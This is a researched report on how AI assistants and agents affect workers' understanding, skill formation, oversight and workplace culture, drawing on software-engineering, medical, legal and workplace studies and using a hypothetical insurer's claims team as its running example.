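The participants understood AI-assisted code less well than their own but much better than a stranger's, so prompting and checking evidently taught them something. They also finished programming in about 14.5 minutes with the assistant, compared with almost 25 by hand, and lost only thirty seconds of that saving afterwards. Quality suffered more, because the share of faults they missed rose from 11.5% to 20%. Whether the time saved justifies the extra missed faults depends on how much harm a missed fault does, which is very little in a prototype and a great deal in a payment system.

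All the participants' programs had passed the researchers' tests before anyone planted a fault in them, so working code is weak evidence that its author understands it. Ten participants admitted to checking the generated code only superficially. Participants who copied more of the assistant's code and pasted more of the task description into their prompts were slower to find faults.

The experiment used small tasks, and participants looked for faults soon after writing the code. Memory explains part of the result, since participants said they had remembered 59% of the faults they found in their own code and 34% of those in the assisted code. They would presumably have remembered less a year later, when many real faults appear, and the gap might then be smaller. The assistant was a fairly small model that the researchers ran themselves, and it answered questions in a chat. Agents that write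 whole programs may leave people understanding less of the code. Oertel and colleagues cite a study of 54 students in which those who built a website with a coding agent knew much less about their own code than those who used a chatbot.

### Handing faults back to AI

*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 people at 12 organisations between February and May 2026, followed by a survey of 80 others. All of them build AI agents for software engineering. One interviewee had not written a line of code in six months but had probably submitted more than 100,000 lines. Another said that a week's changes used to come to a few hundred lines and now came to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had stopped reading them.

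These teams often knew they did not understand the code but carried on because it worked. "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code," one interviewee said, adding that there was no choice but to keep moving. When a fault appears in code that nobody understands, some developers give the code back to the AI agent, which analyses the fault and makes changes. The team then runs tests to check that everything else still works.

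With this approach, the tests can still reveal a wrong result and the agent can often repair it, but nobody understands the code well enough to explain it or predict what a change will do. The approach therefore depends on the quality of the tests. In the survey by Lyu and colleagues, 53.9% of respondents rated it effective, the lowest score of the twelve practices covered. Somewhat more, 67.1%, rated it effective to keep the specifications and tests and have AI regenerate the software when something needs changing.

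Fifteen of the 20 interviewees worked for large technology companies, and people who build agents are likely to trust them sooner than most. The interviewees are therefore a poor guide to what most teams do now, though other teams may come to work the same way.

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources from February 2025 to September 2026, mostly articles by practitioners. It defines cognitive debt as the accumulated gap between what a person or team understands and what their present or future work requires them to understand. The sources describe engineers who avoid parts of a system they no longer trust, and newcomers who find nobody able to explain past decisions. One contrasts a ten-minute fix by someone who understands the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does.

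Some sources propose ways to measure the problem. A team can track how long it takes to recover from failures, or check whether two engineers can explain each of its most frequently changed files. The insurer could similarly check whether two employees can explain each of its most common reasons for refusing a claim.

Tavantzis and colleagues set out to describe practitioners' experiences, so their review does not show how common the problem is. Their sources are also not independent of each other. The number of sources peaked in March 2026, the month after a blog post by Storey, a co-author of the review, popularised the term. The team excluded articles that merely repeated her view, but a writer who has read about a problem is more likely to notice it.

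All this evidence comes from software, which differs from work such as handling insurance claims. A program's parts depend closely on one another, so a badly understood change can do damage elsewhere in the program, while a mistake on one storm claim does not affect the next customer's claim. But programmers have automatic tests, and an insurer has nothing similar to detect an unfair refusal. Cognitive debt may therefore do less damage in a claims team but take longer to discover.

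### Learning a skill with AI

Cognitive debt is a property of a team, so testing whether its members lose skills or fail to gain them takes different evidence. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library (ready-made code) for running several operations at once, and randomly gave half of them an AI chat assistant. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

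Shen and Tamkin carried out the research with Anthropic, whose summary gives average quiz scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill people need most when they supervise AI. Shen and Tamkin think those without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group finished slightly sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

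How people used the assistant seems to have strongly affected how much they learned. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use. Twelve people relied on the assistant to write or debug their code, and the average score for each of their three patterns was below 40%. Another twelve asked it about concepts or for explanations, and the average scores for their patterns ranged from 65% to 86%, about as good as or better than the group without AI. Seven of these twelve asked only conceptual questions and took 22 minutes on average, so they learned well without being slow. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who ask for explanations may be better learners anyway.

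The quiz came straight after a 35-minute session, so it cannot show whether the gap would last. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an older model, though it could already write correct code for both tasks. A better model would have made delegation easier, and the people who delegated learned least.

Other experiments have had mixed results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, a 2026 study with logic puzzles, people improved less with cheap AI help than with none, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Riva and colleagues describe a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted use of an AI tutor raised practice grades by 48%, but students who had it scored 17% lower than the control group in an exam without it. A version of the tutor that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss. In another experiment, university students who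 learned an unfamiliar topic with ordinary AI tools did better on unaided tests, and the gain lasted at least a week.

These results support a narrower claim than the critics make, that AI tends to hold back learning when it does the part of the work that teaches the skill. The customer support staff who kept some of their gains during outages had used an assistant that only made suggestions, so they still did that part themselves.

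### Losing a skill already acquired

Evidence on experienced people is much scarcer. The best-known study concerns colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Riva and colleagues report that, in examinations done without AI, doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before they began to use AI routinely and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. That is one fewer patient with a detected adenoma in every 17 examined, which would matter if AI had caused it.

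The study was observational, so the result could have other explanations. The later patients may have been healthier, or the doctors busier. Once used to AI, doctors may also have treated examinations without it as less important, which would be a change in attention more than a loss of skill. A sample of this size would rarely produce a six-point gap by chance, so something probably changed. Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* presents the result as evidence that endoscopists who routinely used AI performed worse when it disappeared, which is a stronger claim than the design supports. The software only highlights suspicious tissue, so the study may not apply to generative AI.

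The patent-lawyer experiment has a stronger design. Its registered plan, Autor (2025), *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, randomly assigned lawyers to work as usual or to get a specialised AI drafting tool with training, both in the tests and in their daily work. The lawyers would do two rounds of tasks three months apart, and expert raters would score the results without knowing who had used AI. The plan allowed for up to 350 lawyers, and 133 took part. They came from 11 law firms that draft patents for Google, which helped run the experiment.

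The task without AI was correcting patent drafts, which is close to what a supervisor of AI has to do. Seniors kept most of their advantage on it, while juniors showed no average gain. The juniors' assisted work had improved, but they did not turn that improvement into skill of their own. This is milder than deskilling, because they did not end up worse than colleagues who had worked without AI.

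Three months may be too short for a senior lawyer to lose much. It is also too short to show what happens when juniors who learned with AI become seniors, the change that worried Bainbridge.

### From individuals to organisations

The October 2026 review by Riva and colleagues shows that these studies fall well short of establishing the sixth premise. Most of the experiments they reviewed measured individuals over minutes to weeks, and researchers have largely inferred the effects on organisations. The review covers much more than software, and Riva and colleagues deliberately looked for findings against the idea that AI depletes people's abilities.

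The effects of AI on individuals can overstate or understate its effects on an organisation. Suppose three colleagues see an odd refusal, and each has a 30% chance of noticing that it is wrong. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one notices is 66%. If AI use lowers each person's chance to 20%, the team's chance falls to 49%, a smaller proportional drop than each individual's. But if all three rely on the agent's summary of the file, they will tend to miss the same things, and the team's chance could fall as low as 20%. An experiment on individuals cannot show which will happen.

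Riva and colleagues propose that teams will lose more during an outage if their shared AI tools have replaced practice and documentation. Nobody has tested this. Doing so would require following whole teams for a year or more and comparing those that kept practising with those that did not.

### When a lost ability does not return

Understanding of the work may not return as soon as an organisation uses less AI, which would make losing it harder to manage. *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this possibility. Adaptive capacity is the ability to find a new way of working when circumstances change. People maintain it through exploration, which includes diagnosing problems, testing alternatives and correcting mistakes.

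In the model, capacity *z* lies between 0 and 1, and so does exploration *s*. With the numbers Battu uses as an illustration, capacity changes at the rate

4*s z*²(1 − *z*) − (1 − *s*)*z*

The part before the minus sign is the capacity gained through exploration, and the rest is the capacity lost through disuse. Because the gain depends on the square of capacity, halving a team's capacity more than halves its ability to rebuild, at least when capacity is fairly low. Battu's reason is that people learn more from an hour of practice where there are mentors and established routines. Below a certain level, the losses exceed the gains and capacity keeps falling by itself.

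Exploration is 0.85 without AI and falls by 0.6 for each unit of AI use, which is also on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the final capacity.

| AI use | Exploration | Capacity settles at | Unless it has already fallen below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 86% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.6 | 0.49 | Zero | No level is safe |

A team that moved straight to an AI use of 0.5 would keep 71% of its maximum capacity. If it instead used far more AI for a while, let its capacity fall to 20%, and then cut back to 0.5, its capacity would continue to fall, because the threshold at that level of use is 29%. Two teams with identical AI use can therefore end up with very different capacity. The declining team could still recover by cutting its AI use to zero, where the threshold is only 5%. Below 5%, even giving up AI would not help, and the organisation would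 have to retrain people or bring in experienced ones, as Ford did.

The result follows from two assumptions. The first is that a weak ability is disproportionately hard to rebuild. The equation that economists fitted to the Liberty ship yards has no such trap, because a yard that starts building again gains the same experience however much it has forgotten. The second is that AI replaces exploration. If AI instead prompts people to compare explanations or try more alternatives, using it raises capacity in the model. Battu did not estimate the numbers from data, so the thresholds in the table are only illustrative.

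The assumption about rebuilding is plausible for a claims team that has nobody left to teach juniors, but less plausible for one that can hire an experienced handler from a rival, so the trap is more likely for an industry than for a firm. If every insurer lets its juniors approve proposals for ten years, none will find experienced handlers to hire.

### If AI holds the understanding instead

Storey accepts that no single developer understands all of a large system, and cites older research showing this. Programmers have always relied on libraries and copied code that they had not studied, and the claims handlers never knew how the payment system worked either. An organisation needs enough people who understand the work well enough to do it safely.

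A stronger version of this reply starts from Tavantzis and colleagues' definition of cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding a team has and the understanding it needs. Capable AI reduces how much understanding the team needs. If an agent can reliably diagnose and repair a program, the team's debt shrinks even though nobody has learned anything. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees compared AI to compilers, which programmers distrusted at first. Most programmers later stopped writing machine code, and few people would call that a loss of understanding.

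The comparison gets the direction of change right, but an agent, unlike a compiler, does not follow exact rules. A request in ordinary English leaves gaps that the agent fills with assumptions. Interviewees also found that the same agent could produce different results on two runs, and that a supplier's model update could change its behaviour even when their own team had changed nothing.

An AI agent can reread an entire program whenever it needs to, so forgetting the program between sessions hardly matters, but it has no access to knowledge that nobody wrote down. One interviewee described asking a colleague why the code was written in a certain way, and said that "the model has no way to ask". This limitation is partly a design choice, since some teams now set up their agents to stop and ask a person when knowledge is missing. In a survey, 83.5% of respondents rated this approach effective,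 though it depends on the organisation still employing somebody who knows the answer.

*Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026) reports a division of labour along these lines, proposed by experts who met in Singapore and New York in 2026. Agents supply the knowledge of software engineering, while people supply the knowledge of the organisation and remain responsible for the result. This is a sensible arrangement for the first few years, but the proposal is expert opinion, and no one has tested whether the arrangement lasts. Claims handlers learned which customers and estates were unusual by settling claims. If agents settle the claims, it is unclear how the next generation will learn about the organisation.

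### Who checks the AI

Someone still has to catch an agent's mistakes, but 18 of the 20 people Lyu and colleagues interviewed said they lacked a trustworthy way to tell whether an agent's output was good. Some teams judged agents by existing tests simply because they already had them, although those tests could be out of date and reject a better solution.

Organisations can also check an agent's results after deployment. One regulated organisation in the study paired each agent with a second agent that tracked outcomes, such as whether the first had prevented defects. An insurer could track reopened claims and the complaints that customers win. These checks work even if nobody understands the agent, but they come late and don't catch cases where a customer accepts a wrong refusal and never complains.

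The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

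The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Anyone relying on these dates should check the current text of the Act.

The Act's list of high-risk uses covers AI that assesses risks and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance, so an agent that settles claims for storm damage to houses probably falls outside it. Software that detects adenomas is more likely to count as high-risk, because it is a medical device. The Act requires competent overseers, but it does not require anyone to test whether they can still do the work unaided, and the colonoscopy study suggests that using the system may reduce their competence.

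An insurer could run such a test whether or not the law applies to it. Each month, its thirty remaining handlers could each settle ten claims before seeing the agent's proposals. This would give the insurer 300 independent decisions to compare with the agent's, and give the handlers some of the regular practice that Bainbridge recommended. Disagreements would be worth investigating, but agreement would mean less if the handlers had learned the job from the agent, since both might then refuse the claims from the hillside.

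## Effects on workplace culture

A monthly test of this kind would show whether the claims handlers can still judge a claim by themselves, but not whether they bother to in their everyday work, when nobody is comparing their answers with the agent's. That depends on the team's culture, which, according to the sixth premise, will suffer along with the team's understanding of the work.

### Culture as habits that an outsider could record

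Workplace culture can be defined as the shared habits that determine what people check, whom they ask, what they can safely say and what earns them credit. An outsider could record all four by sitting with the claims team for a month. People also use the word for almost anything about a workplace that is hard to measure, but statements about culture in that broader sense are difficult to test.

| Habit | Claims team before the agent | How it might change |
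|---|---|---|
| What people check | The approver phones a customer about a builder with a record of inflated invoices | The approver accepts the proposal if the form is complete |
| Whom they ask | A junior walks over to a senior handler | The junior asks the agent |
| What they can safely say | A handler tells the manager that a refusal looks wrong | A handler keeps quiet for fear of seeming hostile to AI |
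| What earns credit | Settling an awkward claim correctly | Putting the most claims through the agent |

Culture here means the assumptions people act on, which Edgar Schein, who wrote a standard textbook on the subject, separated from the values an organisation professes. For example, an insurer can put "customers first" on its website and still promote the staff who close the most claims.

Culture also differs from morale, which is how people feel about their work. A team that is miserable after redundancies may still check every payment.

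The hardest workplace habit to observe is what people can safely say. The Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson uses the term psychological safety for a shared belief that people can take risks, such as admitting a mistake, without the team punishing them. In a 1996 study of hospital units, she found that better-led units recorded more medication errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report them. If the insurer's staff report fewer errors after the agent arrives, they may therefore be making fewer mistakes or hiding more of them.

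### Rewarding AI use instead of good work

Some employers have made AI use part of how they assess staff. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff in a memo he later published that "reflexive AI usage is now a baseline expectation". Shopify would add questions about AI use to performance reviews, and teams that wanted more staff would first have to show why AI could not do the work.

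Others have ranked their staff by how much AI they use, measured in tokens, the small units of text a model processes. Munis (2026) reports that a Meta employee independently built a league table called "Claudeonomics" covering more than 85,000 colleagues. It gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". Some employees left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals, according to The Decoder.

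*'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Amazon employees ran the company's internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb its rankings. Amazon had told them that the numbers would not affect their performance reviews, but several suspected that managers looked anyway. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

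Both companies soon scrapped the tracking, according to *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026). Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president at Amazon, reportedly told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Heavy use also costs money even when it achieves nothing. Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months, then capped each employee's spending on tokens at $1,500 a month.

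There is a reasonable case for tracking use. DORA argues that a league table is a fairly low-stakes way to get hesitant developers to experiment, and that teams cannot benefit from tools they never try. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his own salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. Even if he is right, a company that rewards token use will also reward people who use tokens without doing useful work, for example by leaving an agent running overnight.

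In the claims team, a weekly table of proposals approved per handler would put the person who stops to question the hillside refusals near the bottom. This would change the culture, as defined here, by altering what earns credit and discouraging checking. The cases from Amazon and Meta show how quickly staff respond to such an incentive, but they don't show lasting harm, since the companies removed the rankings within months. The evidence also comes from press reports about technology companies that have invested heavily in AI.

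### Weak work passed on to colleagues

When people use AI carelessly, others often have to deal with the result. Researchers at BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab used the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks polished but lacks substance. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) summarises their survey of 1,150 American desk workers in August and September 2025. About 40% had received workslop in the previous month, and they estimated that each instance took an average of 1 hour 56 minutes to deal with. Around half thought less of the sender's creativity, ability and reliability. Among people who used AI at work, 18% admitted sending workslop.

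The researchers estimate that workslop costs $186 a month per person, or more than $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 staff. The annual figure is consistent with the monthly one only if the $186 applies to the 41% of staff who receive workslop in a given month (4,100 people × $186 × 12 months = $9.15 million).

Most of that cost is not due to AI. Colleagues sent each other bad memos long before 2022. One of the researchers told AB magazine that dealing with workslop takes about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had not used AI. That is about 17% of the 116 minutes, which would reduce the $9.15 million to about $1.6 million. The true figure could be higher because AI makes it easier to produce more bad documents, or lower because the calculation ignores the time the senders saved.

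The survey has other weaknesses. Respondents had to guess whether a colleague had used AI and remember how long the repair took. People judge such things badly, as when the programmers in METR's first trial misjudged their own speed. BetterUp also sells a product that it presents as a solution to the problem.

In *Workslop*, a preprint based on a survey of 962 full-time American desk workers, 52.7% said they had sent some amount of workslop, almost three times the 18% that Axios reports. The share who had received it was close to the Axios figure, at 38%, and they estimated that it took up around 3.4 hours a month, roughly 2% of a full-time job. Admitting to "some amount" is probably easier than admitting to sending something unhelpful, which may explain part of the difference in sending.

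In the preprint's survey, people were more likely to send workslop if their organisation encouraged AI use, if they had little say over how they used it, and if they felt less psychologically safe at work. This fits the idea that pressure to use AI makes people pass on weak work, but the survey cannot rule out other explanations, such as heavier AI use producing more output of every quality.

*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,534 Microsoft employees on what counts as good and bad practice when a colleague uses AI on work that reaches them. Nearly two-thirds of the answers mentioned reading and verifying the work before sending it. About 19% objected to senders who save themselves effort by leaving more work for the reader. One respondent resented having to do "more work understanding what they're sending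 than they spent creating it". Another admitted to putting work through AI like everyone else, "because they tell me to".

These percentages count what people chose to write about, so they don't measure how often colleagues behave badly, but they do suggest that norms are forming. Staff who expect colleagues to check AI output, and think less of those who don't, are enforcing a habit that managers would find hard to impose. However, *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites Atlassian research in which employees were less willing to recommend a colleague who disclosed using AI, even when the work was equally good. This gives people a reason to hide their AI use, which the next reader needs to know about.

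### Asking the agent instead of a colleague

Much of an organisation's knowledge spreads when people ask each other questions. Sirkka Jarvenpaa of the University of Texas and Liisa Välikangas of the Technical University of Denmark call the result organisational intelligence, the collective knowledge that staff develop by talking, debating and solving problems together. In the Texas McCombs interview *Smart Machines Can Make Organizations Less Smart*, Jarvenpaa describes three ways AI can weaken it.

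People may treat an AI answer as knowledge when it lacks context, such as who recorded a fact, when and why. The answer also doesn't show what is missing. When a machine answers at once, colleagues skip the conversation that would turn someone's vague hunch into a problem the team can name. Teams may also stop questioning answers together, and so never ask whether something similar went wrong before.

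In the claims team, a junior who asked a senior handler about a hillside claim learned about the weather station and found out whom to ask about odd weather. The senior handler learned that juniors were refusing such claims. None of this happens if the junior asks the agent, even if the agent's answer is correct. Jarvenpaa's article reviews other research and contains no new measurements, so the argument needs evidence from elsewhere.

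Surveys suggest that people ask each other less. FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers* reports a 2026 survey of more than 22,000 employees in ten regions. Among regular AI users, 74% now ask a chatbot questions they would once have asked a colleague, and 46% of employees said they knew less about how their colleagues think. The company behind the survey, MyIQ, sells cognitive tests and training, but it says the findings do not establish that AI weakens relationships. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that half of employees chose AI over collaborating with colleagues or supervisors.

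Chow and colleagues tested whether AI makes people less inclined to turn to colleagues for help. They asked 248 knowledge workers to read about ten short work scenarios each, some with AI and some without, and to rate how far they would value, seek and use a colleague's help. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings were 0.24 points lower on average in the scenarios with AI. The drop was largest for brainstorming (0.41) and statistically significant for proofreading (0.26). It was smaller and not significant when people wanted reassurance about their judgement or were looking up facts.

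Scores depended on whether colleagues could see the AI being used, but not on whether it assisted with the task or did all of it. Private use scored 0.31 points lower than use in a shared workspace, where colleagues could follow what a person had already tried. If the AI scenarios were split evenly between the two, shared use would score only about 0.09 points below work without AI, and private use about 0.39 below. Most of the effect would then come from private use. A shared workspace is a cheap remedy, although staff who fear that managers are tracking their token use may not welcome one.

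These are small changes in what people said they would do in an imagined situation. A randomised experiment inside a real firm suggests the opposite. *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* covers 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. Some received an AI assistant that drew on the firm's own knowledge, while others worked as usual. After three months, those with the assistant had more connections with colleagues and exchanged knowledge with them more often. Specialists gained most as sources of knowledge.

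The researchers' explanation is that AI frees time for collaboration and makes its users more worth consulting. Both could happen in the claims team if the agent took over routine claims and the handlers used the time to discuss hard ones. Three months of behaviour at work is better evidence of how people will behave there than a set of scenarios. However, the result may not hold once everybody has the assistant, because part of the advantage may have come from knowing things that colleagues without it did not.

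### Saved time that fills with more work

AI can also change how much work people think is normal. In 2025 Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan, of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months studying an American technology company with about 200 staff. Ye regularly watched people at work, and the researchers held more than 40 interviews. The company bought AI subscriptions and let employees decide whether to use them, according to Tech Brew (2026).

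Ye told Counts, of the same university, that work became more intense in three ways. People took on tasks that would previously have been someone else's, such as product managers writing code. They sent prompts at lunch or in the evening, so natural breaks disappeared. They also kept several tasks going at once, with agents running in the background during meetings. People enjoyed the individual moments but felt busier and more stretched when they looked back.

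Ye expects this to become a cycle in which managers come to treat the extra output as standard, which pushes people to do still more. Tired people who switch constantly between tasks may also make worse judgements. If she is right, people will check AI output less well just as there is more of it to check. The researchers suggest short pauses before major decisions, protected time for concentration, and regular conversations with colleagues.

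The study followed one firm and is still in progress. Without a comparison group, it cannot show whether the same staff would have become busier anyway, as staff at growing technology companies often do. Larger surveys have more favourable results. In the Melbourne research, 26% of employees said AI had increased their workload, stress and pressure, while 40% said it had reduced their workload. Rogelberg also cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of nearly 12,000 frontline employees, in which 42% said regular AI use saved them about a day a week. However, 66% had received little or no guidance on how to use the time, and half were not spending it on other strategic projects.

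Saved time will not automatically go into learning, and it may not go into rest either. If each of the thirty remaining handlers saves an hour a day, the insurer gains 150 hours a week. It could use those hours for difficult claims and training juniors, or it could raise the daily target until handlers have no spare time left.

### Working across specialisms

The strongest evidence that AI can improve how people work together comes from *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Participants were randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI, and spent a day developing ideas for real products. Each pair combined a product development researcher with someone from the commercial side. Independent evaluators scored the proposals.

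| Who did the work | Quality compared with one person without AI (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| A pair without AI | +0.24 |
| One person with AI | +0.37 |
| A pair with AI | +0.39 |

Technical staff working alone without AI tended to propose technical ideas, and commercial staff commercial ones. This difference largely disappeared when they used AI, which is a gain for a company whose departments barely understand each other. An insurer's claims handlers might use AI to understand a surveyor's report or a lawyer's letter, and then have a better conversation with the person who wrote it.

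They might also skip the conversation. AI improved the work of individuals by 0.37 but that of pairs by only 0.15 (0.39 minus 0.24). The researchers tentatively infer that about 60% of the gain for people working alone came from AI doing part of what a colleague would have done. This improves the day's results, but it is also the replacement of colleagues that worries Jarvenpaa. A one-day study can't show what the two departments would know about each other after a year.

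The experiment also shows why morale is a poor guide to culture. Participants with AI reported more enthusiasm and less anxiety than people working alone without it, but they picked the best of their own five ideas only about 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI. Their final proposals were still better because AI had improved all five ideas. People with AI were also about nine percentage points less likely to expect a place in the top tenth, which doesn't fit well with the claim that AI makes people overconfident.

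*The Cybernetic Teammate* covers virtual workshops at one company, Procter & Gamble, mostly between people who did not know each other, using AI models that are now old. The company made gifts to the Harvard institute involved and had paid one of the researchers as a consultant. The European experiment lasted longer and also found that AI brought people together. It supports the result but does not replicate it, because it measured contact between colleagues and did not test whether their ideas became more balanced.

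### Trust after redundancies

None of these experiments involved job cuts, but the insurer's staff have just seen ten colleagues leave. In a laboratory experiment and a field study published in 1987, Joel Brockner and colleagues found that survivors of layoffs reacted worst when they identified with the people who had gone and thought the employer had compensated those people badly. The claims team's juniors learned the trade from those who left, so they probably identify with them strongly. But the leavers chose to accept redundancy pay, which should soften the reaction.

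Employees who keep their jobs after layoffs do not necessarily work less. Brockner and colleagues reported in 1992 that effort was highest among people who felt moderately insecure about their jobs, and lower among those who felt either safe or badly threatened. Output may therefore hold steady or even rise in the months after layoffs, when managers are deciding whether they were a success.

Teresa Amabile and Regina Conti (1999) studied a large high-technology firm before, during and after a major downsizing. Creativity and most of the conditions that support it declined during the cuts, then recovered modestly after the cuts ended.

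Cuts may also make people less willing to share what they know. Catherine Connelly and colleagues (2012) studied "knowledge hiding", which means deliberately withholding something a colleague has asked for, perhaps by pretending not to know. People did this more with colleagues they distrusted. Distrust of an employer may work differently, but the handlers who stay may still be as reluctant to teach the agent as those who left.

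British case studies offer some evidence about AI specifically. The Institute for the Future of Work followed eight organisations, identified by invented names, and CIPD, the professional body for human resources staff, summarises the results. "LargeCo" deployed AI quickly without winning staff over, and found that mistrust was worse where earlier rollouts had led to redundancy consultations. "MemberOrg" first issued guidelines that placed the whole risk of using AI on employees, who became anxious and used it unevenly. It then redesigned the rules with about half its workforce. At "LegalCo", a strict requirement to verify AI output did not slow people down and gave them the confidence to experiment. The cases are plausible and consistent with the older research, but they are short descriptions without measurements, chosen by organisations that campaign for better treatment of staff.

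### AI or haste

Many of these problems occur whenever managers rush a change or set a crude target, with or without AI. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood showed in 2006 that some English ambulance services, faced with a target of reaching most life-threatening calls within eight minutes, recorded a suspicious number of arrivals just inside the limit. The research on layoff survivors also predates generative AI by decades. If an insurer introduces an agent, sets a target for using it and cuts staff in the same quarter, it is hard to tell how much the agent contributed to a fall in trust.

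The intensification study's findings are harder to attribute to hasty adoption, because staff changed their habits even though the company did not force anyone to use AI. Chow and colleagues' experiment also isolates the effect of AI fairly well, since its scenarios included no mandate, deadline or job cut. Workslop comes partly from carelessness, which predates AI, and partly from AI itself. A careless colleague can now produce a ten-page report in a minute, so readers can no longer take length as a sign of effort.

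To test the sixth premise, researchers would have to study AI and job cuts both separately and together. The experiments at Procter & Gamble and the European firm cover only AI, and Amabile and Conti's study covers only job cuts. None of them covers teams that both received AI and lost experienced staff, which is the situation the critics describe.

These studies also provide little evidence about change over time. The surveys of workslop and of people asking colleagues less were each carried out once, and relied on respondents' memory for any comparison with the past. Ye and Ranganathan observed one workplace for eight months, and the European experiment measured networks after three months. Habits such as whom a new recruit learns to ask may take years to settle.

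The insurer could collect better evidence by introducing the agent to half of the claims team six months before the other half. Before the rollout and every quarter afterwards, it would count how many proposals the approvers changed, how often handlers consulted each other and how many of their own mistakes they reported. If the first half's habits shifted and the second half's did not, the agent would be the likely cause. The insurer would have to delay redundancies until the comparison was over.

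## When to move fast and when to wait

Moving too slowly also has drawbacks, though most of the critics' premises concern those of moving too fast. If the insurer postpones its redundancies until such a comparison is over, it keeps paying ten people it may not need, and a rival that skips the comparison may pull ahead.

### The case for speed

Firms learn much of what they need by using AI on their own work. A consultant can't tell the claims handlers which of the agent's refusals to question, because that depends on the estates the insurer covers. The customer support staff who stayed faster during outages needed a few months with their assistant to learn from it. If firms build capability slowly through use, a firm that waits until it is capable will never start.

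Rivals can learn while an organisation waits. An insurer that starts using AI a year earlier has an extra year of corrections from its claims handlers. If it settles simple claims in a day, it may also attract customers from insurers that take a week. Those customers bring more claims to learn from, so its lead can grow.

Careful preparation may also go to waste. Suppose the insurer spends a year designing a process around one model's weaknesses, with extra checks wherever the model tends to misread a surveyor's report. Claude Opus 4.1 was available for only a year, so the model could be withdrawn just as the insurer finished, and its successor might read the reports correctly. An insurer that started with a rough process after a month would have had eleven months of benefit and less work to discard.

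Delay also harms customers. If the claims team receives 12,000 claims a year, half of them simple, and the agent cuts the wait for those from a week to a day, a year's delay means customers wait 36,000 extra days in total. In other industries the harm is greater. Waymo's driverless cars crash at rates below human benchmarks, as Singh, Ghosh and Dai note in *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), so keeping such cars off the road leads to injuries they would have prevented.

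McManus makes the competitive argument for moving fast in the *Fortune* commentary under Lichtenberg's byline. He reports that 65% of public company directors rank AI as the top issue for their board, but only 22% of S&P 500 companies disclose that their board oversees it, and 29% of leaders say their board has the right expertise to advise on using it. Critics could cite the same figures, because moving faster does not make a board better at judging AI projects. McManus, who advises boards on AI for a living, does not recommend haste in everything. He presents Ford as a company that moved before it was ready, and he wants firms to begin with strategy.

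### Anthropic as a guide to other firms

Anthropic has adopted AI faster and more deeply than almost any other company. Claude writes over 80% of the code the company adds to its own software, according to Tom's Hardware. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI has sped up the company's research. Its team spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about 15 staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

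METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

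An organisation can therefore gain a great deal from AI within about a year. But speeding up one step does not speed up the whole process by as much. Anthropic's engineers now add eight times as much code as they did between 2021 and 2025, but the company's *When AI builds itself* describes this as "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that extra code does not bring proportionate progress when other work is the bottleneck.

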